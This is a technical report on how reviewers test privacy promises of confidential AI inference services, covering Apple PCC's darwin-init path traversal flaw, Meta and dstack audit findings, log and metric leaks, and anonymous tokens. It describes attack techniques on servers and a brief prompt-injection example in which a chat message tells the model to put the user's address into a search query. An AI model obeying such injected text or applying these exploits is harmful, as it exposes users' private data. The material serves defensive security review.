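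An important difference between CVMs and PCC servers is what an attacker can do after getting a file onto the machine. Unless developers add a further check, Linux lets a program with root privileges, the highest level of access, start any other program, even one that was never measured. One planted program can therefore be enough to take over a CVM. On a PCC server the planted program should not run, so the attacker has to rely on a file that isn't code, such as a settings file.

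### How a PCC server starts

PCC servers use Secure Boot, as iPhones do, to ensure that only software signed by Apple loads. The kernel then starts a program called darwin-init, which runs as root and prepares the rest of the system. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes what darwin-init does and a flaw in it.

Apple delivers the PCC operating system and services as cryptexes, which are signed bundles of code and data. At each boot, darwin-init:

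1. obtains a configuration that lists the cryptexes to install;
2. downloads each cryptex and unpacks it into a temporary folder;
3. personalises the cryptex, which ties Apple's approval to this particular server, and installs it;
4. compares the result with the configuration;
5. restarts all programs except the kernel, a step called a userspace reboot, which brings up the services that handle requests.

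If any cryptex fails to install, darwin-init stops before the userspace reboot. The server hangs with no services running, so it never receives user data while only partly set up.

A weakness of this sequence, though, is that darwin-init can write anywhere on the server's data volume before the services that enforce the rules of normal operation have started. Any file it leaves there will still be present when they start. Apple changes the volume's encryption keys at reboot, but this doesn't help here because the keys change only when the Secure Enclave restarts, and a userspace reboot leaves it running.

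### Testing a release on a Mac

Researchers can watch this sequence by booting a published release in Apple's Virtual Research Environment (VRE). They can then send it prompts and see which programs run, which files those programs write and which connections they open.

Some questions require changing the software, which Apple allows. Its security guide also describes a "research variant" for deeper study. According to the guide's table of contents, as captured by ConductAtlas, shadow tunneling replaces some of the server's applications with proxies that the researcher controls. A researcher could use it to see how the rest of the system responds when one application behaves incorrectly. Anyone who finds a flaw in modified software should repeat the test on the unmodified release, in case the modification caused the flaw.

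Apple has also released the source code of the VRE tools, so researchers can examine how the virtual server differs from a real one.

| Part of the server | In the VRE | How far a test result carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Programs outside the kernel | Identical to production, according to Apple | A flaw here probably exists in production too |
| Kernel and early boot process | Adapted for a virtual machine | A result may not apply to a real server |
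| Secure Enclave | Virtual | Tests cover its software, but not the chip's resistance to attack |
| Graphics processor | The Mac's own, shared with the virtual machine | Inference works, but speed and timing may differ |
| AI models | Demonstration models | Answers may not match those of the production models |
| Configuration and surrounding network | Under the researcher's control | Tests cannot show who could control them in Apple's data centres |

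The last row matters for judging the most serious PCC flaw that a researcher is known to have found with the VRE.

### Writing files as root in CVE-2026-20685

*Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) identifies the researcher as Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry. He found a way to make darwin-init write files outside the folder where it unpacks cryptexes.

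When darwin-init downloads an archive, it reads the first four bytes to decide how to unpack it. It uses special routines for two Apple formats and a general-purpose routine for everything else. Tar, a common archive format on Unix systems, has its identifying bytes 257 bytes into the file, so darwin-init uses the general-purpose routine for tar archives.

The general-purpose routine added each file name in the archive to the destination folder's path without checking the name. A file name can contain instructions to move up to the parent folder, and with enough of them, an archive could place a file almost anywhere on the data volume. This type of flaw is called path traversal. darwin-init's unpacking library has options that guard against such names, but Apple's code didn't switch them on.

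Two other safeguards might have caught the archive. One, a function for validating the cryptex configuration, is empty in Apple's published source code. The other is an optional SHA-256 hash of the archive in the configuration, which lets darwin-init reject an altered download. An attacker who supplies the configuration can leave the hash out. Selmanaj confirmed the flaw by exploiting it in a running release, so the finding does not depend on the published source code alone, which Dittmar and colleagues found is not always a reliable guide to what PCC runs.

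The archive also had to contain a valid cryptex. Otherwise the installation would have failed and the server would have hung before the planted file had any effect.

PCC's logging service, splunkloggingd, starts if it finds its configuration on the data volume. Selmanaj had root access to that volume, and Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that he wrote a configuration there naming his own server, and the service then sent its data to it. The attack ran no unapproved code, so the trust cache did not block it.

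#### What the attacker needed

The attacker had to control the configuration or the archives that a server receives while it boots, so an ordinary user could not have carried out this attack by sending a prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes Apple's description of the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position". That could be a member of Apple's network staff or an intruder who had already reached the network inside a data centre.

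Selmanaj ran his test in the VRE, where he controlled the configuration, and used no production servers. The test therefore shows what darwin-init would do with a malicious configuration, but not how hard it would be to get one to a real server. If Apple's genuine configurations always include the hash, an attacker who could replace only the archive would fail.

Apple has published a different kind of evidence about its production systems, a SOC 3 report (Apple, 2026), which is a public audit report on a company's internal controls. In it, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's assertion that its controls over the PCC provisioning system, which prepares servers for use, were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple disclosed the flaw 18 days after that period ended, so the vulnerable code was probably in use for at least part of it. That doesn't contradict the audit, because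 auditors who examine controls don't normally search programs for bugs, but it means Apple's users need both audits of controls and searches for bugs.

#### What attestation covered

According to Cyber Security News, Sentry found that PCC's attestation appeared to confirm the approved software and cryptexes but did not measure files on the writable data volume. An iPhone therefore probably would not have distinguished a server with the planted settings file from a clean one.

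The attack exposed a gap in what Apple promised to make visible. Apple says that attestation covers all code on the server, and this remained true throughout the attack, but the planted file changed how the approved code handled information about users' requests.

#### What data escaped

During test prompts, the logging service sent out the identifier of the app that made each request, the type of task, request identifiers and information about groups of devices. It also sent response times and token counts, which reveal roughly how long a prompt is. Apple's source code reportedly marks some of this information as unsuitable for public logging.

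The flaw broke Apple's promise about metadata, but Sentry's demonstration did not recover the text of a prompt or an answer. An attacker who can write files as root might be able to expose that text by planting a different file, though nobody has publicly shown one that does.

The public severity score is also hard to reconcile with an attack that starts by writing files as root. GCVE's *FKIE CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a score of 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot alter anything. Cyber Security News attributes the score to Apple, but the database lists its source as secondary.

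#### Apple's fix and payment

Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 and disclosed it on May 18, 2026. It said it had addressed a path handling issue "with improved validation", which should stop an archive from placing files outside its folder. Apple did not mention any change to attestation in its notice, so another flaw that lets an attacker write to the data volume might have the same effect. Researchers can look for such a flaw by checking which programs read settings from that volume.

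Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, the maximum it advertises for accessing request data or other sensitive information about a user from a privileged network position. The payment suggests that Apple took the metadata leak seriously. The case is also good evidence that the VRE works as intended, because an outsider found a serious flaw without access to Apple's data centres and Apple accepted the result.

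### Looking for unmeasured inputs

Selmanaj's attack depended on unmeasured inputs, in this case files that influenced the server but that attestation didn't cover. Every confidential inference server has some unmeasured inputs, because user prompts, the current time, and the provider's future certificates can't be known in advance. In its lessons from the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every other input if they can, and to treat whatever remains unmeasured as hostile.

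A reviewer can search for mistakes by listing everything that the host or the network supplies after the measurement, or outside it. In a CVM, the list usually includes:

- disks and shared folders;
- environment variables and other startup settings;
- tables that describe the hardware;
- virtual devices and the channels for talking to them;
- the clock, network addresses and downloaded files.

The reviewer then changes one item at a time, boots the CVM and requests an attestation.

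| What happens after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The measurement changes and the client refuses to connect | The measurement covers the input |
| The CVM rejects the input or stops | The software checks the input, so a hostile host can interrupt the service but may not be able to do more |
| The CVM starts with the same measurement but behaves differently | The input may be a way in, and the reviewer should find out how much it controls |
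| Nothing changes | The CVM may ignore the input, or use it only in a situation the test didn't create |

The hardest part is making the list complete, because the Linux kernel can communicate with thousands of kinds of device. Hess and colleagues recommend smatch, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running the code. Developers working on Intel's TDX technology have added a rule to smatch that flags places where the kernel reads a value supplied by the host.

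In the kernel of Meta's CVM, the rule flagged the driver for a particular hardware switch. The CVM didn't seem to need this switch, but the kernel could still load the driver. A malicious hypervisor could have presented a fake switch to the CVM and then sent the driver harmful values. The reviewers recommended removing drivers like this and having the kernel accept only devices on a fixed list.

They also tested the interfaces by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. They booted Meta's CVMs with altered data disks, altered startup files and a modified hypervisor. Four of their findings concern inputs from the host, all of which Meta fixed before the launch.

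### Environment variables that loaded hostile code

When one of Meta's CVMs started, its host attached a virtual disk containing configuration files, certificates and proofs from the transparency log. The CVM copied a fixed list of these files into its own file system. Nothing measured the disk, and the host could change it.

One of the files set environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Most are harmless, but one on Linux makes a program load an extra library of code. The CVM passed every variable in the file to a service that carried monitoring data and ran as root (TOB-WAPI-13).

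In the reviewers' scenario, a Meta engineer with access to the host replaces the disk with one that sets this variable and contains the hostile library, disguised as a transparency proof. The CVM loads the library, which replaces the main service with a copy that sends users' chats out through the logs. The measurement doesn't change, so phones connect as usual. The CVMs with GPUs had the same weakness in another service.

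The reviewers rated the flaw high severity. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables from the file. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Without slashes, a value can no longer contain the path to a file in another folder. For the longer term, the reviewers advised Meta to pass outside data in ordinary configuration files, because environment variables can affect programs in ways their developers didn't intend.

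### File names with a hidden line break

TOB-WAPI-14 concerned the script that copied files from the same disk. The list of permitted files included a wildcard pattern that matched any file in the proofs folder with the right ending. This wildcard let the disguised library into the CVM.

The script wrote the names of the matching files into a list, one per line, and gave the list to a copying program. But a Linux file name can contain a line break. The copying program would read such a name as two files and might copy the second one to a place that the developers had not approved.

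At the time of the review, the wildcard stood for a file, not a folder, so an attacker could place the extra file only in the top folder of the file system, where it would probably do nothing. The reviewers therefore rated the finding informational. A small later change, such as a wildcard for folders, could have let an attacker overwrite one of the system's basic programs.

The script also followed symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A hostile disk could contain a link to the CVM's private keys, and the script would then copy the keys to a place where they might end up in logs.

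Meta's script now copies the files to a temporary folder first and rejects unsafe links. It separates file names with a null character, which Linux doesn't allow in file names. Meta has also removed the wildcards from the list.

### Forged hardware tables

On most PCs and servers, the operating system learns what hardware it is running on from ACPI tables, which the firmware provides at startup. In a virtual machine, some of the hardware is emulated, so the hypervisor writes the tables.

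ACPI tables can contain descriptions as well as small programs that the operating system executes, such as instructions for starting up a device. The measurement of Meta's CVMs did not cover these tables (TOB-WAPI-17).

The reviewers wrote a table for a nonexistent device, with startup instructions that write a recognisable number to a chosen memory address. After booting a virtual machine with this table, they found the number at that address. Encrypting the CVM's memory against the host does not prevent the attack, because the CVM's own operating system carries out the instructions.

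A hostile engineer could use such a table to read messages or keys, or to alter the kernel and run other code, while the attestation remained valid. The reviewers rated the flaw high severity and reported it to AMD, which recommended a virtual security chip inside the CVM to measure the tables during boot.

Meta instead replaced the bootloader with one based on Stage0, firmware from Google's Project Oak. The hash of the expected tables is now part of the CVM's measurement, and the bootloader checks the tables from the hypervisor against that hash. The hash therefore also appears in the public log. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta also publish the tables themselves, since outsiders can't tell from a hash what instructions a table contains.

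### I/O ports that a CVM did not need

A processor can exchange data with devices through numbered channels called I/O ports. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor is at the other end of these channels. Meta's CVM had ports open for a keyboard, timers, a serial console and other devices, many of which a server with no screen or user hardly needs (TOB-WAPI-22).

The most worrying was a virtual device that QEMU, the hypervisor Meta used, provides for passing firmware and settings into a virtual machine. The host had delivered the forged ACPI table through this device. The device can also pass in other files, and a malicious hypervisor might use it to write data of its choice into the CVM's memory or exploit a flaw in a driver.

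The evidence for this attack is weaker than for the forged tables, because the reviewers only simulated it. They used a program inside the virtual machine to fetch a hostile file and write it to memory. A real attacker would have to do this from outside with a modified hypervisor. The reviewers rated the problem medium severity and found that Meta's production settings already disabled automatic login on the serial console and kept the kernel's boot messages off it.

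Meta's kernel now has a list of permitted ports and ignores the others. The serial console is available only in debug mode, and phones running WhatsApp reject servers in that mode. Intel's developers use a similar list for TDX.

### zkSecurity's audit of dstack

Providers that build on shared open-source software inherit its boot process, including any flaws. Phala's *Dstack Completes Security Audit* (2025) says that dstack powers Phala Cloud, which offers protected CPUs and GPUs, and that this was dstack's first audit. Two consultants carried it out between May 26 and June 13, 2025. Their report, zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), describes a system whose measurement covers more than that of Meta's early design but still leaves openings for attackers.

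Intel TDX stores the measurement of the initial firmware in a register that nobody can change after launch. Four more registers record what happens later. Software can add an event to one of these but cannot erase or replace its contents:

**new value = H(old value ‖ event)**

The final value depends on every event and their order. The CVM sends clients a list of the events with its attestation. A client can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the values Intel's hardware signed.

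In dstack, three of these registers cover the boot process, including the kernel, its startup settings and the hash of the main file system. The fourth covers the application. Before the CVM requests any secret keys, it records a hash of the file that lists the containers to run and their settings. To check a release, reviewers can calculate the expected boot values with a separate tool that doesn't require a TDX machine.

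#### Measured firmware that trusted the host

The only high-severity finding among those described here concerned dstack's firmware, which comes from an open-source project that offers two versions for TDX. Phala had used the basic version, which is designed for a trustworthy hypervisor, rather than the one that adds protections against a hostile hypervisor.

Unlike Meta's virtual disk, this firmware was measured, and the attestation identified it correctly. Changing inputs and checking whether the measurement changed would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the firmware interacted with its host. The auditors found it by comparing the build settings with the firmware's documentation, and Phala switched to the other version.

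#### Files from a shared folder

A dstack CVM copies its configuration from a folder on the host. The auditors found that the copying code followed symbolic links, the same mistake Hess and colleagues had found at Meta. The host could replace a configuration file with a link to a special Linux file that exposes the kernel's memory, and the CVM would copy part of its own memory into a working folder.

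The copy stayed inside the CVM, where the host could not easily read it, and the CVM had not yet received any application keys. The attack would probably make the boot fail. But the memory already contained random values that protect the kernel, and some of them might have appeared in an error message. zkSecurity rated the flaw medium severity. It warned that checking a file before copying it would not be enough, because a hostile host could wait until after the check and then replace the file with a link before it was copied. Phala has issued a fix.

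One of the shared files contains the application's encrypted environment variables. Encryption keeps the host from reading them, but it does not show who wrote them. The encryption key is public, so the host could encrypt its own values and replace the file. An attacker might, for example, change the account that an application uses for an outside service.

The attack that worked on Meta's CVM would fail here, because the measured application file lists which variables the CVM will accept. zkSecurity suggested adding digital signatures to the encrypted file or having each application verify its own values. Phala expanded its security guide and said it planned to add built-in authentication. Until it does, application developers are responsible for the check.

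#### A measurement that nobody checked

Application developers can include a script that runs in the CVM before their containers start. The script is part of the measured application file, so changing it changes the fourth register, which should have made the script safe.

The problem was in the service that hands out secret keys. A dstack application keeps its identity when its developer updates it, so that the new version can open the old version's encrypted disk. The key service is supposed to check that the developer has approved the update. In the default test setup described in dstack's instructions, the service had no rule requiring this approval and gave the keys to any version.

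A hostile host could therefore add a script that leaks secrets, start the altered application and receive the original keys. A client that later checked the attestation would detect an unfamiliar application and refuse to connect, but by then the host could already have used the keys to read stored data. Reviews of similar systems should cover the rules for releasing keys as well as the rules for accepting connections.

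#### Login programs left in the production image

The auditors ran the same type of script in a production CVM to look for programs that let someone log in through a console. Phala's build process was supposed to remove these programs, but two remained.

Neither was active, and the auditors knew of no direct way for a host to start them. An attacker who found one might have opened a root shell after boot without changing the measurement. Phala removed more of these components in response. Inspecting the finished image was useful because the build instructions appeared to disable console logins.

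#### The limits of the audit

In its announcement, Phala says the results "validate" its design. This overstates the results, because the firmware had trusted the host until the auditors pointed it out. zkSecurity called the audit "a solid entry point" and recommended separate reviews of the key service and of the library that verifies Intel's attestations. Both are essential to users' privacy but were outside the audit's scope.

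Phala has since responded to further findings about dstack's attestation in *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening*, which says that the company has deployed fixes for every flaw it accepted and has no evidence of real attacks. It did not accept a complaint that dstack ties its attestation to a long-lasting certificate key and not to each connection. Trail of Bits rated a similar design at Meta a high-severity flaw. Phala argues that an attacker would first have to extract the key from a CVM, and that the right response would then be to stop accepting that release.

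This response can begin only after somebody notices the theft, and it also shuts out every honest server running the same release. Meta's fix puts the phone's nonce into every attestation report, which keeps an attacker from reusing an old report even if nobody notices the theft.

The update also lists work Phala still had to do, including a startup check that an attached GPU is in confidential mode. Customers who use dstack with GPUs should find out whether their version includes this check.

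## Checking what the server stores and sends out

To test a provider's promise to keep no data, a reviewer has to search every place where data could remain.

### Why deletion depends on the software

No cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete every copy of a chat. Suppose a protocol had the server exchange messages with the phone to prove that the chat was deleted. A dishonest server could copy the chat to a spare disk and then follow the protocol exactly. The phone would receive the same messages as it would from an honest server, so it could not detect the copy.

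Deleting encryption keys protects only recorded traffic. If the phone and the CVM use a new key for each session and both erase it afterwards, someone who recorded the encrypted traffic can't decrypt it later, even after breaking into the server. But the server held the readable text during the session, and the phone can't verify that the server erased the key.

Attestation helps by identifying the program. A reviewer can then read the software and watch it run to check that nothing in the program saves the chat and that the operating system stops other programs from doing so. If both are true, the reviewer can conclude that the chat disappears once the server reuses or clears the memory.

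### What would count as a leak

The basic test is again to put a unique marker in a prompt and search for it afterwards. This test would miss data in another form, such as the stored gradient from which Husain and Nguyen recovered photographs.

The tester can catch some of these cases by sending two prompts of equal length but different content, resetting the server to the same state before each one, and comparing what the server sends out. Timestamps and random identifiers will differ anyway, so the tester also needs several runs with identical prompts to learn the normal variation. These tests would miss a program that leaks only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, so someone also has to read the code.

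| Exit | Test | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Cause errors while the server handles a marked prompt | Text from the prompt in an exported entry |
| Performance metrics | Compare the numbers after prompts that differ only in content | A number that depends on what the prompt says |
| Crash dumps | Crash each program that reads user text, in the middle of a request | A memory file or error message containing the marker |
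| Remote diagnostics | Run every command during a request, with the host's access controls off | A reply containing user text or raw memory |
| Outbound calls | Record all connections and compare them with the permitted list | User data going to a service that the request does not need |
| Caches | Send the same long prompt twice to one server | A consistently faster second answer, or the first prompt still in memory after the request |
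| Safety classifiers | Send prompts that do and do not trigger a warning | A log entry, counter or traffic size that shows which was which |

The cache test needs a server that the tester controls, because a live service may send the second prompt to a different machine. On a live service, a researcher can instead check whether an answer depends on an earlier request, as outsiders have done with PCC. In the Google Cloud version of PCC, Apple replaces the shared inference software after a short time, which limits how long any data left over from earlier requests can remain.

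### Three ways to filter logs

Apple has published the source code of PCC's log filter, so a reviewer can check whether any permitted field could hold user text. But the filter doesn't control where the logs go. In the attack that exploited CVE-2026-20685, Apple's logging service sent its data to the researcher's server.

Meta has separate rules for unstructured logs, which are free-text messages, and structured logs, which have fixed fields.

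The CVM writes each unstructured message unfiltered to a file inside the CVM and sends a copy to an exporter, a separate program that discards any message that does not match an approved pattern. Each application's owners write its list of patterns and have to review it regularly. The list is part of the attested image, so Meta can't change it unnoticed. A reviewer should look for open-ended patterns. For example, one that allowed "could not read:" followed by any text could release part of a chat.

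The host can't read the unfiltered file, but the file could undermine Meta's promise that an attacker who breaks in later will find no earlier requests. If a program printed part of a chat, that text might stay in the file until the CVM shut down. Meta reboots its CVMs "regularly" but doesn't say how often.

At startup, logs also leave the CVM unfiltered until it has created its TLS key pair and linked it to an attestation report. The CVM can't return to this unfiltered period, and no user data should have arrived before it ends. However, Meta's CVMs now create a new key pair for each request, so the period might last until the first phone connects. A tester should therefore put a marker in the first request after a reboot.

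Structured logs contain fields such as a request identifier, the operation and the type of error. The application itself removes sensitive data from them, mainly from error traces, which list the functions that were running when something failed. This is weaker than using a separate exporter, because a bug in the application could also break its filter.

During the audit of Google, Anderson and colleagues noticed that the company's tool for investigating crashes displayed each program's error output, which would expose any user data the program had printed there. Google replied that it tags all processing that involves user data, and that the tag follows the data from program to program. When the logging code detects the tag, it removes any text that a programmer did not write into the code. For example, an error message that quoted a user's email would keep its standard wording but lose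 the quotation.

Google's programmers don't have to approve messages one by one, but its method is less safe than Meta's when something goes wrong. If a bug removes the tag, the message goes out in full, whereas Meta's exporter blocks any message it does not recognise. Google said it has automated tests for bugs in the redaction but could not rule them out. It gave this explanation after the auditors had issued their report, and the auditors did not test it. They recommended that outside auditors evaluate the logging rules.

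### Metrics can carry information too

Meta exports its applications' counters without filtering them inside the CVM, reasoning that they contain only numbers and no user data. But a 64-bit number can hold eight letters of text, and reading a counter of blocked answers before and after a single request would show whether the server blocked the answer. Meta says it prevents outsiders from inferring a classifier's verdict from the size of the traffic to it, but a badly chosen counter could reveal the same verdict. Meta relies on the owners of each service to review their counters.

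Meta also exports figures for the whole CVM, such as processor load, memory use and the GPU's temperature and power draw. It limits how often these figures update, so that they reveal less about any one request.

Google's technical brief of November 2025 promises that Google will see only anonymous statistics, for instance ones protected by differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that one person's data has little effect on a published result. In its basic form, the guarantee for any possible result is:

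**P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)**

The same limit applies in the other direction. P is a probability, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely, and at ε = 5, it can make it up to about 148 times as likely. Google's brief gives no value for ε. It also says that other software, running inside a TEE, combines the individual data into statistics. Reviewers would also have to check what that software keeps.

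### Crashes and remote diagnostics

A crashing program can leave behind a core dump, which is a copy of its memory. Google turned off core dumps for the three programs that it says handle raw user data, and none appeared in its demonstration for NCC Group. But two settings in the program that runs the model enabled a remote option for core dumps. Google said this option collected only metadata, not memory contents.

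The safety filter, which runs on separate servers and reads the model's answers, may not be part of any of the three programs covered by the crash test. An answer can reveal as much as a prompt, since a summary of an email repeats the email's contents. If the filter wasn't covered, the test missed a place where user data is readable.

Meta's engineers can't log in remotely to its production CVMs, so they send commands from a small fixed set to a diagnostic service inside each one. The service omits from its reports any part of a crash trace that it can't match to a known function, because that part might contain user data. It also limits how often engineers can run some commands, since many small measurements could add up to a leak.

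Software on the host stores the list of people who may use this service. An administrator who controls the host could presumably change the list, so a reviewer should assume that an attacker can send any command, and should judge the service only by what it can return.

### Permitted connections

Google's rules block outgoing data by default but permit more than 370 connections. The auditors tried to judge from each service's interface definition whether the service might affect privacy. Some links to these definitions did not work, and others led to several possible definitions, from which the auditors picked the most likely. They found few obvious problems but marked some connections for further review.

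Even a perfect list would not have stopped a malicious program. Google's team acknowledged that such a program could ignore the rules, which exist to reduce accidental leaks. Preventing deliberate leaks therefore depends on keeping malicious programs out of the system.

Data can leave Meta's CVMs only through a few controlled paths, so a reviewer has fewer to examine. Each path leads to a machine that Meta controls, so the data must be encrypted or harmless before it leaves the CVM.

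### Web search from inside Private Processing

One of these paths now carries readable text derived from users' chats. When a question needs current information, such as a sports score, a model in the CVM writes a search query based on the prompt and relevant parts of the conversation. The CVM sends the query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to an outside search engine.

Meta used to promise that it could not read anything from the chat. With search on, it promises that it will receive only short queries, without the user's identity, and that the user can see each query and turn search off. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of at most 100 characters each. The total of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, is more than enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. A query that contains a name also identifies someone, whatever Meta has removed from the request.

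Some features also let a phone connect directly to a CVM after the relay has helped choose it. This can reveal the phone's network address to Meta. If search uses such a connection, Meta might be able to match a query to an address by timing.

The October 2026 white paper does not fully reflect this change. It still says in its threat model that features "do not share any data with anyone else", and concludes that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a message in a group chat could tell the model to include the user's address in its next search. The sender would not normally see the query, but a Meta employee with access to the search traffic could. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta says it limits the number of searches partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

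Anyone with the feature can test part of the new promise. WhatsApp can export a report of what a phone sent to Private Processing, including the search queries, if the user has first switched these reports on. A tester could mention an invented name early in a conversation, ask an unrelated question about the news, and check whether the name appears in a query. No test of this kind appears to have been published, and both public audits of Private Processing date from 2025.

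### Google's server-side memory

Google plans a larger change to Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), published on September 23, introduces a "persistent memory layer" that works across a user's devices. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that the system has until now erased all context at the end of each task. With the new memory, someone could start a conversation on a phone and continue it on the web, though Google presents this as a possibility, not a finished product.

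Each user will have an encrypted database on Google's servers, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the assistant needs the database, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected server. The server decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again.

Google thus now promises to keep only data it can't read, instead of promising to keep nothing. In the 2025 brief, Google wrote that "attackers cannot access past data", because none was kept. An attacker who takes over a protected server while it is using someone's database could now read months of history. But users gain a way to delete data without relying on Google's storage. They can make the database unreadable by destroying every copy of the key, provided that no server kept the key or the decrypted data.

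The memory may also make users easier to track. In 2025, Anderson and colleagues found that Google could not tell whether two requests came from the same person. But a server that fetches the same database each time a person visits could link those visits without knowing the person's name, unless Google hides which database is being fetched.

Google has published the results of an independent audit, but Pogorelec does not say whether it covered the memory. NCC Group's 2025 review came too early to cover the memory. Future reviewers could check whether the server erases the key after each session and whether a device detects when the storage system supplies an old copy of its database.

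### When an assistant passes data to outside tools

Web search is a simple case of a broader objection to confidential inference, which is that even a perfect TEE protects data only while the data is inside it. An assistant that books a doctor's appointment has to tell the clinic who the patient is and perhaps why they are coming. The clinic's computer receives readable text, may keep it for years, and isn't covered by the attestation that the phone checked. Assistants send out more data in this way as they do more for their users.

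The same problem affects Apple's promises. Apple requires PCC to use personal data "exclusively for the purpose of fulfilling the user's request", which allows it to send a name to the clinic. But doing so would break the broader promise that nobody but the user can access the data, unless users understand that promise to exclude data sent to tools.

One reply is that the patient would have had to tell the clinic anyway. This is a good answer for details the task requires, but it doesn't cover extra details the model includes. Attestation can't show that a model will leave those out.

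Providers can also limit what the server sends out and show it to the user, as Meta does with search queries. But a length limit does little to protect sensitive facts, which are often short, and a user who sees a query after the model has sent it can't take it back.

A stronger protection is to run the tool inside the protected area. Meta already loads a list of trending topics into its CVMs, which might let the model answer some questions without a search. This works for reference material but not for a booking, which has to reach the clinic. The clinic could run its own system in a TEE and prove this to the assistant, but somebody would then have to review that system's software too, and the clinic's staff would still need to read the appointment.

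The objection therefore applies to whatever the assistant sends out, while the rest of the conversation stays protected. To measure how much an assistant discloses unnecessarily, reviewers could fill a conversation with marked details irrelevant to the task, ask the assistant to book the appointment, and count how many of those details reach a test version of the clinic's booking system.

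## Testing what network traffic reveals about users

Even if nobody can read a chat on the server, the provider might work out who sent it. It could then steer that person's requests to a machine it had tampered with, and non-targetability would fail. Reviewers need to test whether the provider can do this, and whether someone watching the network can learn what a chat is about without decrypting it.

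### Hiding the sender behind a relay

In Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), the phone encrypts its request for the provider's gateway but sends it through another company's relay. For Private Processing, Meta describes five steps:

1. The phone puts the first message of a TLS session into a web request, along with an anonymous token.
2. It encrypts this request with the gateway's public key and sends it to Fastly's relay.
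3. The relay removes the phone's network address and forwards the request to Meta.
4. Meta's gateway decrypts the request, checks the token and picks a CVM.
5. The CVM accepts the TLS message and continues the handshake.

Fastly can't decrypt the request, and when Meta's gateway does, it gets only the token and an encrypted TLS session. If the two companies compared logs, they could match requests by arrival time. Only a contract forbids them from comparing logs, and Hess and colleagues did not review it.

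For features that connect directly to the CVM once the relay has helped choose it, Meta relies on random selection from a minimum number of servers and a strict limit on retries. Without the limit, an attacker could make connections fail until the phone reached a compromised server. In a hypothetical pool where one server in 1,000 is compromised, a single random choice would reach it 0.1 percent of the time, but 700 tries would reach it about half the time.

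### A token that its issuer cannot recognise

Meta has to stop people from flooding the service, but counting each account's requests would identify the sender. The phone therefore collects a limited number of tokens while logged in and uses them anonymously later. The server must check that a token is valid without identifying its owner.

The protocol uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody has a practical way to work back from the product to the number. G is a fixed public point, sk is the server's secret number, and Y = sk·G is its public key. Hess and colleagues give this simplified version:

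1. The phone picks a random value x and converts it into a point, H(x).
2. It picks a random number r and sends the server B = H(x) + r·G.
3. The server, which knows whose phone this is, returns S = sk·B.
4. The phone removes the mask by computing T = S − r·Y.
5. Later, the phone sends x and a hash of x and T through the relay.
6. The server computes sk·H(x), hashes it with x, and accepts the token if the two hashes match.

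The mask cancels out because S contains sk·r·G, which is the same as r·Y:

**T = sk·H(x) + sk·r·G − r·Y = sk·H(x)**

Here is the arithmetic with ordinary numbers, though they would give no security. Let G = 1, sk = 7, H(x) = 5 and r = 10. The phone sends 15 and receives 105. It subtracts 10 × 7, leaving 35, which is 7 × 5. The server sees 15 in step 2 and x in step 5, but it can't match the two because any x could have produced 15 with a suitable r.

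Google's system uses blind RSA signatures, which work on the same principle. The phone multiplies its token by a random mask, the server signs the result, and the phone divides the mask out, leaving a valid signature on a token the server has never seen.

### How a dishonest server could mark its users

In the version of Private Processing that the reviewers examined, the phone couldn't check whether S was correct (TOB-WAPI-2). Meta engineers could have made the server return a random point to one chosen person, whose token would later fail the check in step 6. Everyone else's tokens would pass, so the failure would identify the target. An honest server would reject the request, but a dishonest one could accept it and send it to a compromised CVM.

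Meta's server now sends a proof with every answer, and the phone rejects the token if the proof fails. The proof shows that the server multiplied B by the same secret number that produced its public key, without revealing that number. In the standard form of this proof, the server picks a random number k and computes:

**c = hash(G, Y, B, S, k·G, k·B)**

**s = k − c·sk**

The server sends c and s. The phone calculates s·G + c·Y and s·B + c·S, which equal k·G and k·B if the server answered honestly. The phone then puts both results into the hash and checks that the output is c. A server that returned a random point would have practically no chance of finding a c and s that pass.

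The proof doesn't help if the server gives people different public keys. Phones fetched the token key from the issuing server itself, about once every two days (TOB-WAPI-1). The server could have given one person a unique key, answered their requests correctly under that key and supplied a valid proof. Any token that later verified under that key would have belonged to that person.

The gateway's OHTTP key had the same weakness (TOB-WAPI-3). Phones downloaded it daily from a Meta server that identified the requesting account. If the server gave each account a different key, the gateway could identify the sender by which key decrypted the request. The chat would stay encrypted under TLS, but Meta could route it to a machine of its choice. The OHTTP standard requires applications to guard against this kind of tracking.

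Phones now get both keys from Fastly. Meta signs the keys and the app checks the signature, so Fastly can't substitute its own. Meta can't give one person a special key without Fastly's help, and the system already depends on the two companies not colluding. Hess and colleagues rated all three flaws medium severity and confirmed the fixes in April 2025.

They advised against publishing frequently changing token keys in a transparency log instead. Old and new keys both have to stay valid for a while to keep the service available, so Meta could withhold the new key from one person, then recognise that person as the only one still using the old key.

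Some of these attacks are easy to imitate. An outsider can compare the keys that different phones receive, but the other tests need a server that the tester controls.

| What the tester does | What a sound client or system does |
|---|---|
| Returns a random point in place of S | The phone discards the token |
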